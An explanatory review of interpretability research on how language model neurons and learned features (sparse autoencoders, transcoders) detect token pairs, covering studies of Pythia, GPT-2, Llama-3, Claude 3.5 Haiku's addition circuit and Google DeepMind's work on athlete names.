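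A probe can need three neurons even when features do not share neurons. For example, a model might represent "living female soccer player" with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer". This does not explain the "social security" neurons, because each of them responds to the combination rather than to either word alone.

The evidence for dedicated neurons in OPT is compatible with the evidence for shared neurons in Pythia. Voita and colleagues counted neurons with short lists of triggers, and most of the neurons that failed their test could be shared. They also found that dedicated neurons are more common in larger models, whereas Gurnee and colleagues took their examples of sharing from models with at most a billion parameters. There are also far more possible pairs than tokens, so a model has enough neurons to dedicate some to many tokens but to only a tiny fraction of pairs.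 A search for pair detectors is therefore likely to find groups of neurons. Learned features are one attempt to separate what such neurons mix together.

### Pairs that count only in one language

A neuron's response to a pair may also depend on the wider context. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that fires on German text. They found it with a one-neuron probe, which distinguished German from English with an F1 score of 0.97 (F1 combines precision and recall).

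To see what depends on this neuron, the researchers fixed its activation at its average value on English text. Prediction loss on German text rose by more than 10%. Part of the increase was direct, because the neuron's output weights promote common German tokens. The rest came through later layers. The researchers isolated this indirect effect by changing what those layers received from the neuron while keeping its direct contribution to the logits.

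They then collected 189 German three-token sequences that the model normally predicted well, but badly without the neuron. To make sure the model was using these tokens and not the rest of the sentence, they placed each sequence after 20 randomly chosen common German tokens. Holding the German neuron's activation fixed more than doubled the loss on these sequences. Later neurons apparently recognise and continue the sequences only when the German neuron is active.

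In terms of the hand-built neuron, "the text is German" is a third condition with its own positive weight and a correspondingly higher threshold. Quirke and colleagues speculate that this reduces interference, because unrelated English text can no longer trigger a German pattern. But they chose sequences that depend on the German neuron, so their results don't show how common this arrangement is. They also found that the later step does not correspond to individual neurons, which is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' evidence for sharing.

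The model learned the sequences and the German neuron at about the same time, early in training. At that point, fixing the neuron hardly affected the model's predictions of the sequences. The effect grew gradually over the rest of training, while those predictions improved only slightly.

A detector that works only in German fails step 4 if its token pair also occurs in other languages, because the neuron stays off there. A neuron can also recognise a feature reliably even if the model does not use that neuron. At some point in training, 229 neurons could identify German with an F1 score of at least 0.85, but for most of them, holding the activation fixed had no noticeable effect on prediction.

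### Predictions from one token

Neurons in early layers that promote a plausible next token may be doing bigram prediction, which requires only the current token. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest part of a trained model that can do bigram prediction on its own. They used Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to a billion parameters.

They left the weights as they were and trained a mask, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each weight. The masked model multiplies each weight by its number, so 1 keeps the weight and 0 removes it. Training minimised

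cross-entropy(bigram probabilities, masked model's predictions) + λ × average mask value

The first term is small when the masked model predicts what usually follows the current token. The second term penalises every weight the mask keeps, and a larger λ makes the penalty stronger. During training, the researchers gradually sharpened the mask until each weight was either fully kept or fully removed. They did not mask the embedding, unembedding or normalisation weights.

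About 10 million weights were enough to approximate a bigram model's predictions in every model, regardless of size. Chang and Bergen measured the match by comparing surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual next token. In Pythia 1B, the surprisals of a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights (not counting embeddings) had a correlation of 0.959 with those of a true bigram model. The full model's correlation was 0.632, because it also uses the rest of the context.

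The first feed-forward layer held more of the subnetwork's weights than any other layer. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, 82% of these weights were in feed-forward layers and 18% in attention layers. The first layer also changes the residual stream most clearly from representing the current token to representing the next one. Chang and Bergen measured this with linear maps from each layer's output to the embedding and to the final layer's output. In GPT-2 large, the first layer reduced the typical rotation needed to reach the final output from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees.

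Finding a subnetwork by training a mask is weak evidence that the model uses it, since the training might assemble one from weights that normally do something else. Chang and Bergen even found fairly good bigram subnetworks in models with random weights, especially when they added trained embeddings. Their stronger evidence is that when they removed the bigram subnetwork from trained models, the models produced incoherent text that repeated one common token. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect.

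These subnetworks take only the current token as input, so they do not show that the model detects token pairs, despite their name. Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward layers of each block in parallel, so its first feed-forward layer receives only the current token and cannot detect pairs. A search for pair detectors in Pythia has to start at the second layer.

The result also qualifies the simple account of bigram prediction, in which the direct path from embedding to unembedding is enough to predict bigrams. Every masked model kept that path intact, yet the best match still required about 10 million other weights, so the direct path alone does not seem to predict bigrams well in these models. One would expect those other weights to include neurons that, for example, fire on "weather" and promote "patterns".

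### Rare tokens, last layers and arithmetic

More recent studies have mostly chosen neurons by their effect on predictions rather than by what triggers them. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) replaced the activation of each neuron in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models with its average and measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed. About 1% of the neurons had an unusually large influence on this loss, and no such group stood out for common tokens.

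The influential neurons tended to be active together, though Liu and colleagues found no clear evidence that these neurons form separate modules. Liu and colleagues call them rare-token neurons, but they are not detectors in Voita and colleagues' sense. The measure does not distinguish increases in loss from decreases, so a neuron that makes rare tokens harder to predict counts as much as one that helps. It also does not show what activates the neuron.

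Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, tried to describe every neuron in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, using 512,000 tokens from Wikipedia. He could assign clear roles to 27 of the 3,072 neurons. Some promote common words such as "the" and "in", some suppress wrong candidates, and one fires at paragraph boundaries. The rest, about 3,040 by his count, remained entangled.

A strong or easily described response was a poor guide to a neuron's importance. On the 11% of tokens where Balogh's "exception" neurons are most active, five of them produce 54% of the layer's output by size. Removing these five raised perplexity by only 0.2%, while removing ten others that produce 23% of the output raised it by 1.3%. Removing the group that includes the paragraph neuron lowered perplexity slightly.

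Balogh also tested whether this layer stores facts. On 160 factual prompts, he added up the contributions of the entangled neurons and checked whether they promoted the right answer. The right answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts, mostly ones with few possible continuations, such as "300,000 km per" followed by "second". The neurons did badly on arbitrary associations such as capital cities. The test covers one layer of one small model from 2019, and earlier layers may well store such facts, but it suggests the last layer is a poor place to look for them.

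Arithmetic is a cleaner setting because the two inputs are known exactly. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita studied three Llama-3 models in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026). These models represent every whole number up to 999 as a single token. They gave the models the same sums as symbols, Python code and word problems. For each format, they ranked neurons by how much the answer's probability changed when they replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on a different problem.

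Many of the highest-ranked neurons were the same in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The neurons therefore affect the answer, which a search based on activations alone could not show.

To label what these neurons respond to, Naganna and colleagues checked whether the inputs that activate a neuron most follow a simple pattern. One neuron can have several labels. In Llama-3-8B, for addition written in symbols, 406 labels describe a single number, such as a range it falls in or a pattern in its digits, and only 85 describe both numbers. Another 1,813 describe the result, but these come from projecting the neuron's output onto the vocabulary, so they describe what the neuron promotes more than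 what triggers it.

An ordinary neuron that adds up evidence cannot detect identical numbers, because it cannot fire on "3 + 3" and "5 + 5" without also firing on "3 + 5" or "5 + 3". It cannot separate two names from their crossed versions for the same reason. The gated neurons in the Llama models can do this by multiplying, and earlier layers could also have prepared the comparison. Among the shared neurons for addition, the researchers found none labeled as identical-number detectors for symbols, six for code and four for word problems.

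The labels are much looser than the criteria for OPT. They require a match of only 0.6 and depend on the strongest activations. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons received exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, although the sets overlapped considerably.

### How a search can go wrong

The amount of text limits which pairs a search can find. If two tokens each make up one in 10,000 tokens and occur independently, their pair is expected 0.05 times in 5 million tokens, so the search will almost certainly miss it. A detector can miss one occurrence and still catch 95% of them only if there are at least 20, and collecting 20 would take about 2 billion tokens. If the pair is already known, inserting it into many random contexts, as Quirke and colleagues did, requires much less text.

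Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can mislead, even with a lot of text. Gurnee and colleagues checked the neuron for "prime factors" on 10 billion tokens, and in 16 of the 20 strongest examples it fired on "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Anyone who saw only these 20 would think it was a specialised German neuron and miss "prime factors" and everything else that activates it. A better sample also includes medium and weak activations.

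Summary scores can hide the same problem. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others were on section headings, which were so rare among the randomly chosen counterexamples that they barely affected the score. Averaging activations over a passage, as *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) does to study stories, is also unsuitable for finding pairs, because a neuron that fires once in 100 tokens would average only 1% of its peak.

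The first token of a text needs special treatment. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), it causes extremely large activations in the middle layers of nearly every model tested, whatever the token is. Full stops and line breaks can have a similar effect. Voita and colleagues left the start-of-text token out of their counts because it caused most of the activations of many neurons.

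Leaving the start token in could easily hide a detector. Dividing 5 million tokens into texts of 2,048 gives about 2,400 start tokens. A neuron that fires on all of them and on 1,000 occurrences of "weather" would get only 29% of its activations from "weather" and fail step 5.

The biggest obstacle in current models is that neurons are never clearly off. With SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely used gated design, nearly every neuron has a nonzero activation at every token, so the first step of the search would record all of them as firing on every token.

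A cutoff solves this only partly, because the results can depend heavily on the cutoff chosen. Balogh's main exception neuron, which uses GELU, fires on 71% of tokens if any activation with an absolute value above 0.1 counts, and on 11% if the activation has to exceed 1. The lower cutoff can also count a neuron as firing when it is below its threshold, because GELU outputs less than −0.1 for pre-activations between about −1.5 and −0.25. Balogh repeated his main analyses with cutoffs from 0.01 to 1 to check that the overall pattern remained.

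A gated neuron can have a large activation without its gate being open. With a gate pre-activation of −1 and a linear reading of 3, a SwiGLU neuron outputs −0.81. With both at 1, it outputs 0.73. The search therefore has to treat positive and negative activations separately, with a list of triggers for each. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does this by giving many neurons two descriptions. For one neuron in layer 19, the positive description mentions groups and locations, while the negative one is the token "Wins".

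## Choosing between neurons and learned features as the unit of analysis

The three neurons that together identify "social security" also fire on unrelated phrases, so Gurnee and colleagues could find them only because they knew which phrase to look for. To find detectors spread across several neurons without knowing the pairs in advance, researchers train a second network that splits a layer's activity into learned features. Each feature corresponds to a direction, such as a fixed combination of neurons, and only a few features should be active on any one token.

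### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder receives a layer's neuron activations, written as a vector x, and tries to rebuild them.

1. An encoder calculates an activation for each feature, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ). Here eᵢ holds the feature's input weights, cᵢ is its bias, and b is a constant vector that all features share.
2. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ, a vector of length 1, by the feature's activation and adds up the results. The rebuilt vector is x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ.
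3. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity, so the network learns to use few features at a time.

There are usually more features than neurons. In the earlier example, four neurons stored six names. "Michael Jordan" activates neurons 1 and 2, which gives the vector (1, 1, 0, 0), and "Tim Duncan" activates neurons 1 and 3. If each feature copied one neuron, rebuilding "Michael Jordan" would take two features with a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing along (1, 1, 0, 0) needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty on total activation favours one feature per name. With a suitable bias, that feature also stays off when only neuron 1 is active, so its encoder works like the readouts for shared neurons.

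A sparse autoencoder can show which combination of neurons goes with a token pair. Multiplying the learned feature's direction by the layer's output weights shows what that combination promotes. But the autoencoder does not receive the layer's input, so it cannot show how the layer detected the pair.

### The one-layer model with 512 neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and mostly studied one with 4,096 features.

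One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. When its activation is above 5, the share is 98%. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron that correlates with it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random initialization, had a very similar feature (correlation 0.91).

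Other features are closer to pair detectors. In one of the larger autoencoders, over a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts. Such a feature combines a token with a condition on the surrounding text, much as a pair detector combines two tokens.

To compare features with neurons, one of the researchers scored how well he could explain 412 ranges of activation, without knowing whether each came from a feature or a neuron. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The ranges covered weak activations as well as strong ones.

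The features did not capture everything the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit to prediction. A larger autoencoder, with 131,072 features, kept 94.5%.

The method also produced many single-token features when run on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, so a feature that fires cleanly on one token may reflect the text more than anything the model has learned. The other features from the shuffled model made little sense. In the trained model, switching features off changed the predictions as expected. This is independent evidence that the features reflect what the model learned, because the autoencoder's training didn't use their effects on the output.

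### Transcoders

A transcoder learns to predict the layer's output from its input, again with few active features. It has the same form as an ordinary feed-forward layer but is usually much wider. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

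A transcoder feature reads the residual stream, so one can calculate its weight on each token and check whether the feature is an AND of the two, as with the hand-built "Michael Jordan" neuron. A transcoder therefore provides a candidate mechanism for detecting the pair, whereas a sparse autoencoder only shows that the activations distinguish the pair from other inputs.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer version, where each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. They asked an 18-layer model to complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. In layer 1, the first with a feed-forward part, they found a feature that already identifies the pair "Michael Jordan". Other contributing features responded to "Michael", to celebrities,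 or to the full name together with unrelated things. One of these fires more strongly on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan", so learned features can mix meanings too.

The largest transcoder Ameisen and colleagues trained for this model only roughly matched the original layers. When it replaced all the feed-forward layers, the model's top next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts in a test set that excluded the easiest predictions. To study a single prompt, they therefore add back the transcoder's error at each layer and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed. The combined system then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Each feature's pre-activation is also a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, so they can draw a graph of what led to the answer.

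### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues used this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, completes "calc: 36+59=". The model works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer in parallel:

1. Features on the two numbers represent their last digits, their exact values and their approximate sizes.
2. Attention brings this information to the "=" sign.
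3. There, a lookup feature becomes active for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Another lookup feature responds to the approximate sizes, with one number near 36 and the other near 60.
4. The last-digit lookup activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The approximate lookup activates one for sums near 92.
5. These combine to activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

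The lookup feature for 6 and 9 stores a fact about that pair, taking the two digits as input and giving 5 as output.

The model needs the lookup step because a single feature for "the sum is 5" would also fire on some wrong sums, just as one neuron for two names also fires on a crossed name. Ameisen and colleagues call this a parallelogram constraint. Separate lookup features can each handle a combination of digits, and a later feature can respond to all the combinations that give the same last digit. The constraint applies to their transcoder as well as to ordinary neurons, so some of the lookup structure could come from the transcoder.

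They tested the graph by changing the activity in Haiku itself. For each group of features, they set the activations to the negative of their original values, which is a stronger change than setting them to zero.

| Suppressed features | Effect |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The last-digit path weakens, the size path stays mostly intact, and the answer becomes 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | The answer becomes 91 |
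| Approximate sizes of the numbers | The size path weakens and the last-digit path is unaffected |
| Lookup for 6 and 9 | The probability spreads over a range of about 5 numbers |
| Sum ends in 95 | The probability spreads over a wider range |

The answer of 98 is consistent with the model adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The interventions are evidence for two separate paths and a last-digit lookup between input and answer, but not for a precise rule about what happens when an input is missing.

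A more direct test is to replace one lookup entry with another. Anthropic's researchers found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The correct year is 1995, the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the first volume. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This shows that the model uses the lookup even in text that contains no explicit sum, and that the active entry determines the last digit of the year.

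By contrast, Naganna and colleagues labelled far more neurons in Llama-3-8B as responding to one number than to both. The difference could arise because lookup entries are spread over many neurons, although the two studies also used different models and methods.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives another account, in which models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by something like turning the dial of a clock. In a simplified version, the ten digits sit on a circle, 36 degrees apart, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. A model that adds this way would not need a separate entry for each pair of digits.

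These accounts may describe the same computation differently. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) notes that many separate features could accurately approximate a continuous structure. A table of lookup features could then correctly predict the effects of interventions but still be more complicated than necessary.

### When a replacement network uses another mechanism

A more serious problem is that a transcoder can produce the right outputs in a way that the original layer does not. Olah's demonstration uses a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two ReLU neurons per input are enough:

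|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs found almost exactly these neurons. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. Even when p made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised p as a whole and produced the whole answer for it. The ordinary features for the first three inputs shifted so that they did not activate on p. The transcoder had therefore memorised the answer for p, which the original layer computes without treating p specially.

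The sparsity penalty can lead a sparse autoencoder to learn one feature for a combination that occurs often, because this lowers the total activation. Representing the input (1, 1, 1) with three ordinary features takes a total activation of 3, while one unit-length feature in that direction takes √3, or about 1.73. The penalty also favors features for pairs that the model does detect, so it cannot by itself distinguish these from pairs that are merely frequent. For example, if a layer had one neuron for "hot" and another for "dog" and added their outputs, a transcoder could still learn a "hot dog" feature. That feature's activation would have a positive non-linear excess, meaning that it responds more to the pair than the sum of its responses to each word alone, although the layer's output would have none. Showing that the model detects a pair therefore requires measuring the excess in the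 model's own activations or outputs.

The memorised feature can be recognised by its errors on inputs near p. Suppose it outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) in each of the first three places, which is correct for p. If x₁ drops to 0.5, the correct output is (0.5, 1, 1), but this feature alone gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so lowering one input has wrongly lowered the outputs for the other two.

To correct the transcoder, Olah added a penalty for differences between its Jacobian and that of the original layer. A Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the absolute-value layer, each input affects only its own output, whereas the memorised feature connects all three. Calculating the full tables would take a lot of computation in a large model, so the penalty compares the effects of small changes in random directions. It removed the memorised feature, though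 some of the ordinary features remained slightly inaccurate.

Olah calls these results very preliminary and does not claim that Jacobian matching is the ideal solution. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. An exact match may also be undesirable in a real model, because a feature that shares ten neurons with others causes many small side effects that a good explanation should leave out.

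Cross-layer transcoders can also hide the intermediate steps of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, tests them on a toy model that computes a yes-or-no function in several known steps. The transcoder replaced the chain of steps with a sum of single-step shortcuts that gave the same behaviour. It could do this because an early feature can write directly to a later layer's output. In a model that detects "New York" and then "New York Times", such a transcoder might show an early feature for the full phrase and leave out the intermediate step.

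The addition graph came from a cross-layer transcoder, so the match with Haiku's outputs is weak evidence for the graph's intermediate steps. The interventions are better evidence because they change activity in Haiku itself. Ameisen and colleagues report that, across prompts, such tests generally agree with their graphs, with some deviations. But they hold attention fixed during the tests, so the tests would miss any effect on where the model attends.

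### The case for neurons

Neurons are part of the model, so they cannot introduce a mechanism of their own, and using them requires no extra training. Ye and colleagues tested whether learned features are enough of an improvement to justify these risks. They applied SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, to the neurons of five language models. One version used all the neurons, and another kept only the ten most active on each token and set the rest to zero. These are some of the results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters:

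| Unit | Predictable from a description | Finds known concepts | Concept splitting (lower is better) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.699 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 | 0.637 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.160 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 | 1.000 |

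For the first column, a language model writes a description of each unit and then uses it to predict where the unit is active. Learned features score slightly higher than neurons, but the differences are small compared with the variation between test settings. Neurons do better on concept splitting, where several features together represent one simple concept.

The tests do not seem very demanding, since an untrained layer with random weights scores 0.679 in the first column. Using all the trained layer's neurons improves on that by 0.03, and using sparse autoencoder features improves on it by 0.10. Keeping only the ten most active neurons raises the score to 0.772, but those neurons account for only 16% of the variation in the layer's output.

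One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind, using the ten strongest examples for each unit. He found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 35 of the autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features. The transcoder's advantage came mostly from units that respond to surface patterns such as particular words. A detector for a fixed phrase would probably belong to that category, so the advantage may matter more for token pairs than for abstract concepts.

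This is a much smaller gap than Bricken and colleagues found. A layer with 512 neurons may use each neuron for more features than a modern layer does. The methods also differed, since Ye and colleagues showed only the strongest activations, which can make shared neurons look more specialised than they are.

Neurons and transcoder features are not interchangeable, even when they score similarly. For 66% of the transcoder's features, Ye and colleagues found no neuron with output weights in a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.3). These features may be artifacts of the transcoder, or they may separate patterns that the neurons mix together. The mismatch doesn't show which explanation is right, because even a real token-pair feature would have a cosine of only 0.22 with each neuron if it were spread evenly over 20 neurons with perpendicular output weights.

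*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares neurons with sparse autoencoder features by how many of each it takes to explain a behaviour. The task was to choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". The researchers ranked every unit in Llama-3.1-8B by its estimated effect on the choice, then kept only the highest-ranked ones active and fixed the rest at their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons active preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. Fixing those neurons and leaving the rest active removed almost all of it. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the same number of neurons.

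Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the entries of the layer's output vector, where the output weights have already mixed the neurons together, instead of the neuron activations. Circuits built from those entries were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neuron activations. The choice of ranking method accounted for the rest of the gap.

The same researchers traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. The researchers concede that circuits of this size still contain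 too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

These results favour starting with neurons when the pair is already known. If a few neurons distinguish the pair from its half-matches, as with "social security", a learned feature adds little. Learned features are more useful for finding unknown pairs and for grouping dozens of neurons that work together, as long as interventions on the original model confirm the findings.

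### Training models with fewer connections

One can also try to train a model whose neurons are easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues first tried this by letting very few neurons be active at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. Suppose four equally common inputs are each followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to only one input, the model can predict the next token perfectly for that input but must split its probability evenly among three tokens for the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two inputs, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two inputs, even though no two inputs are ever present at once.

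In November 2025, OpenAI researchers restricted the connections instead. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models similar to GPT-2 in which training forces most weights to zero, leaving each neuron with at most a few dozen connections. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then removed every part the task did not need by fixing it at its average activation. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, with a few understandable connections between them. In such a model, it might be possible to read a pair detector directly from its few input weights, as in a hand-built layer.

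In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, making the weights sparser reduced the models' capabilities. The models are also extremely expensive to train and run, and the researchers doubt that anyone will train frontier models this way. They hope instead to build one fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, and have preliminary results on using sparse models to explain an existing ordinary model.

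A small circuit can also misrepresent the model it came from. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 post, replicates the main results on three language tasks and gives four lines of evidence that pruning produces unfaithful circuits. Pruning selects for small circuits that perform the task, but such a circuit can work differently from the full model. The post therefore argues against judging interpretability methods only by how small a circuit they can find for a given level of performance.

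## Testing how a trained model combines two tokens

The "Michael Jordan" neuron began as a hypothesis about a real model. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind asked how a language model gets from an athlete's two-token name to their sport. Many people share a first name or a surname, so the model usually has to combine both tokens to identify the sport.

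Google DeepMind's team studied Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model they found that could give the correct sport for many athletes. Each prompt gave one example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, followed by another athlete's name, and the model had to supply the sport. The dataset covered 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The team kept only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. A lower threshold would have let in athletes whose sport the model had not learned, since a guess among three sports is right a third of the time.

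### Cutting the problem down to five layers

The team first looked for the parts of the model that contribute the sport to its prediction. The most important was an attention head in layer 16 (counting from 0), which attends from the end of the prompt back to the last token of the name. Multiplying this head's matrices by the unembedding vectors of the three sports gives one residual-stream direction for each sport. These directions form a sport readout that comes directly from the weights, without any training.

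They then removed as much of the model as they could and checked how often the readout was still right.

| Version | Names right |
|---|---|
| Whole model | 100% |
| Sport readout at the last name token | 98% |
| Name without the prompt, no attention from layer 2 on, readout after layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, with the readout after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, with layer 1's feed-forward output fixed at its average | 81% |
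| Two-token names only, with attention weights also fixed | 86% |

The whole model scores 100% only because the team selected athletes for whom it answered correctly. The last row covers a smaller set of names, so it is not comparable with the rows above.

Attention in layers 0 and 1 turned out to be essential, because it brings the first name to the surname's position. After that, attention hardly matters for finding the sport. For two-token names, the input to layer 2 is then a constant plus

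first(Michael) + last(Jordan)

where each token has one vector as a first name and another as a surname. This is the same kind of sum that the hand-built detectors receive. The feed-forward parts of layers 2 to 6 turn it into a vector from which the readout gets 86% of the names right. The question is how those five layers do it.

### Two hypotheses

Google DeepMind's team called the first hypothesis single-step detokenization, where detokenization means turning several tokens into one concept. Under this hypothesis, each neuron computes the AND of the tokens itself and writes out everything the model knows about the athlete. A neuron can respond to several athletes, so it also fires on some crossed names, but many neurons respond to each athlete, and only the correct facts are written by all of them. The readouts for random subsets work in much the same way.

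The hypothesis makes three predictions. The five layers should work in parallel, without using one another's output. The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. And the neurons that write the sport should compute the AND themselves.

The second hypothesis, hash and lookup, has two stages. Early layers scramble the sum of tokens into a code for the whole name, nearly at right angles to the code of every other name, including names that share a token. Later neurons detect these codes and output facts. This would avoid the limit on crossed pairs. If all codes have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a neuron whose input weights are the sum of the codes for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" gets an input of 1 for both names and 0 for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan".

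Scrambling a name's tokens doesn't depend on which sport the person plays. The strict form of the hypothesis therefore predicts that the early layers treat familiar and unfamiliar names alike and don't make the sport any easier to read from the activations. The sport should become readable abruptly, once lookup begins. The model may use different neurons for different facts about a person.

The team did not expect either account to be exactly right. They stated both in a strong form so that experiments could contradict them.

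### Three tests of the single-step account

To test whether the layers depend on one another, the team took each pair of layers and replaced the earlier layer's contribution to the later layer's input with its average. They left the earlier layer's direct contribution to the sport readout intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the replaced contribution came from layer 2. The damage was clearer in the loss than in the accuracy, because several components support each answer and the correct sport often still scores highest when one is removed.

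This rules out only the simplest single-step account. Suppose each token in "Michael Jordan" contributes 1 to the input of a layer 3 neuron with a threshold of 2.5, and layer 2 always doubles the surname's vector. The input is then 1 + 2 = 3, which activates the neuron. Without the doubling, the input is only 2 and the neuron stays off, so cutting the path disrupts recognition of the name even though layer 2 has detected no pair.

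For the second test, the Google DeepMind team collected nine facts the model knew about Michael Jordan, including his sport, his college state, his draft year, his number 23 and the film *Space Jam*. They replaced the activation of each neuron in layers 2 to 6 with its average, one neuron at a time, and recorded how the log-probability of each correct answer changed. If the same neurons supplied every fact, the effects on any two facts would be strongly correlated. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between his draft year and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

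This is evidence against the idea that a single neuron writes out everything about a person, but it covers only one person. Other neurons may also compensate when one is missing, which makes the effects of single neurons harder to interpret.

In the third test, the team measured each neuron's non-linear excess before and after its activation function to find where the AND is computed. The excess is zero for a neuron that only adds its two inputs. The hand-built neuron with a bias of −1 has an excess of 0 before ReLU and 1 after it, so it computes the AND. A neuron with a pre-activation of 2 for the full name and 0 otherwise has an excess of 2 both before and after, so it only passes on an AND that an earlier layer computed.

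With about 100 first names and 100 surnames, the team had, for each athlete, about 100 names that shared only the first name, about 100 that shared only the surname, and about 10,000 that shared neither. For each athlete, they multiplied each neuron's increase in excess by its direct effect on the sport readout, then added up the results. The median athlete's total was about 23% of the whole excess at the readout.

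Some neurons therefore seem to AND the tokens and write the sport directly, but for a typical athlete they supply only 23% of the effect. Most of the rest passes through an intermediate step. Google DeepMind's team regards this as strong evidence against the single-step account, but is cautious about relying on such a complicated measurement because it involved many subjective choices, such as leaving out neurons whose excess did not increase. The exact percentage is less certain than the finding that intermediate steps matter, which the path test also supports.

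### The baseball neuron

Neuron 6045 in layer 5 looked like part of a lookup stage. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it is more active on the baseball player 89.3% of the time (its ROC AUC, where chance is 50%).

The model also uses this neuron, whose output raises "baseball" and lowers "football" through the head in layer 16. Fixing the neuron's activation at its average increased the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which is like lowering the probability of the right answer from 85% to 75%. Setting the activation to zero increased the loss to 0.559, or a probability of 57%.

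The neuron uses information about the players beyond any "plays baseball" signal from earlier layers. It could be amplifying such a signal, since its input weights point partly along its own output weights, with a cosine of 0.456, and partly along the directions that promote baseball. But when the team removed these directions from the neuron's input, its AUC fell only to 83%.

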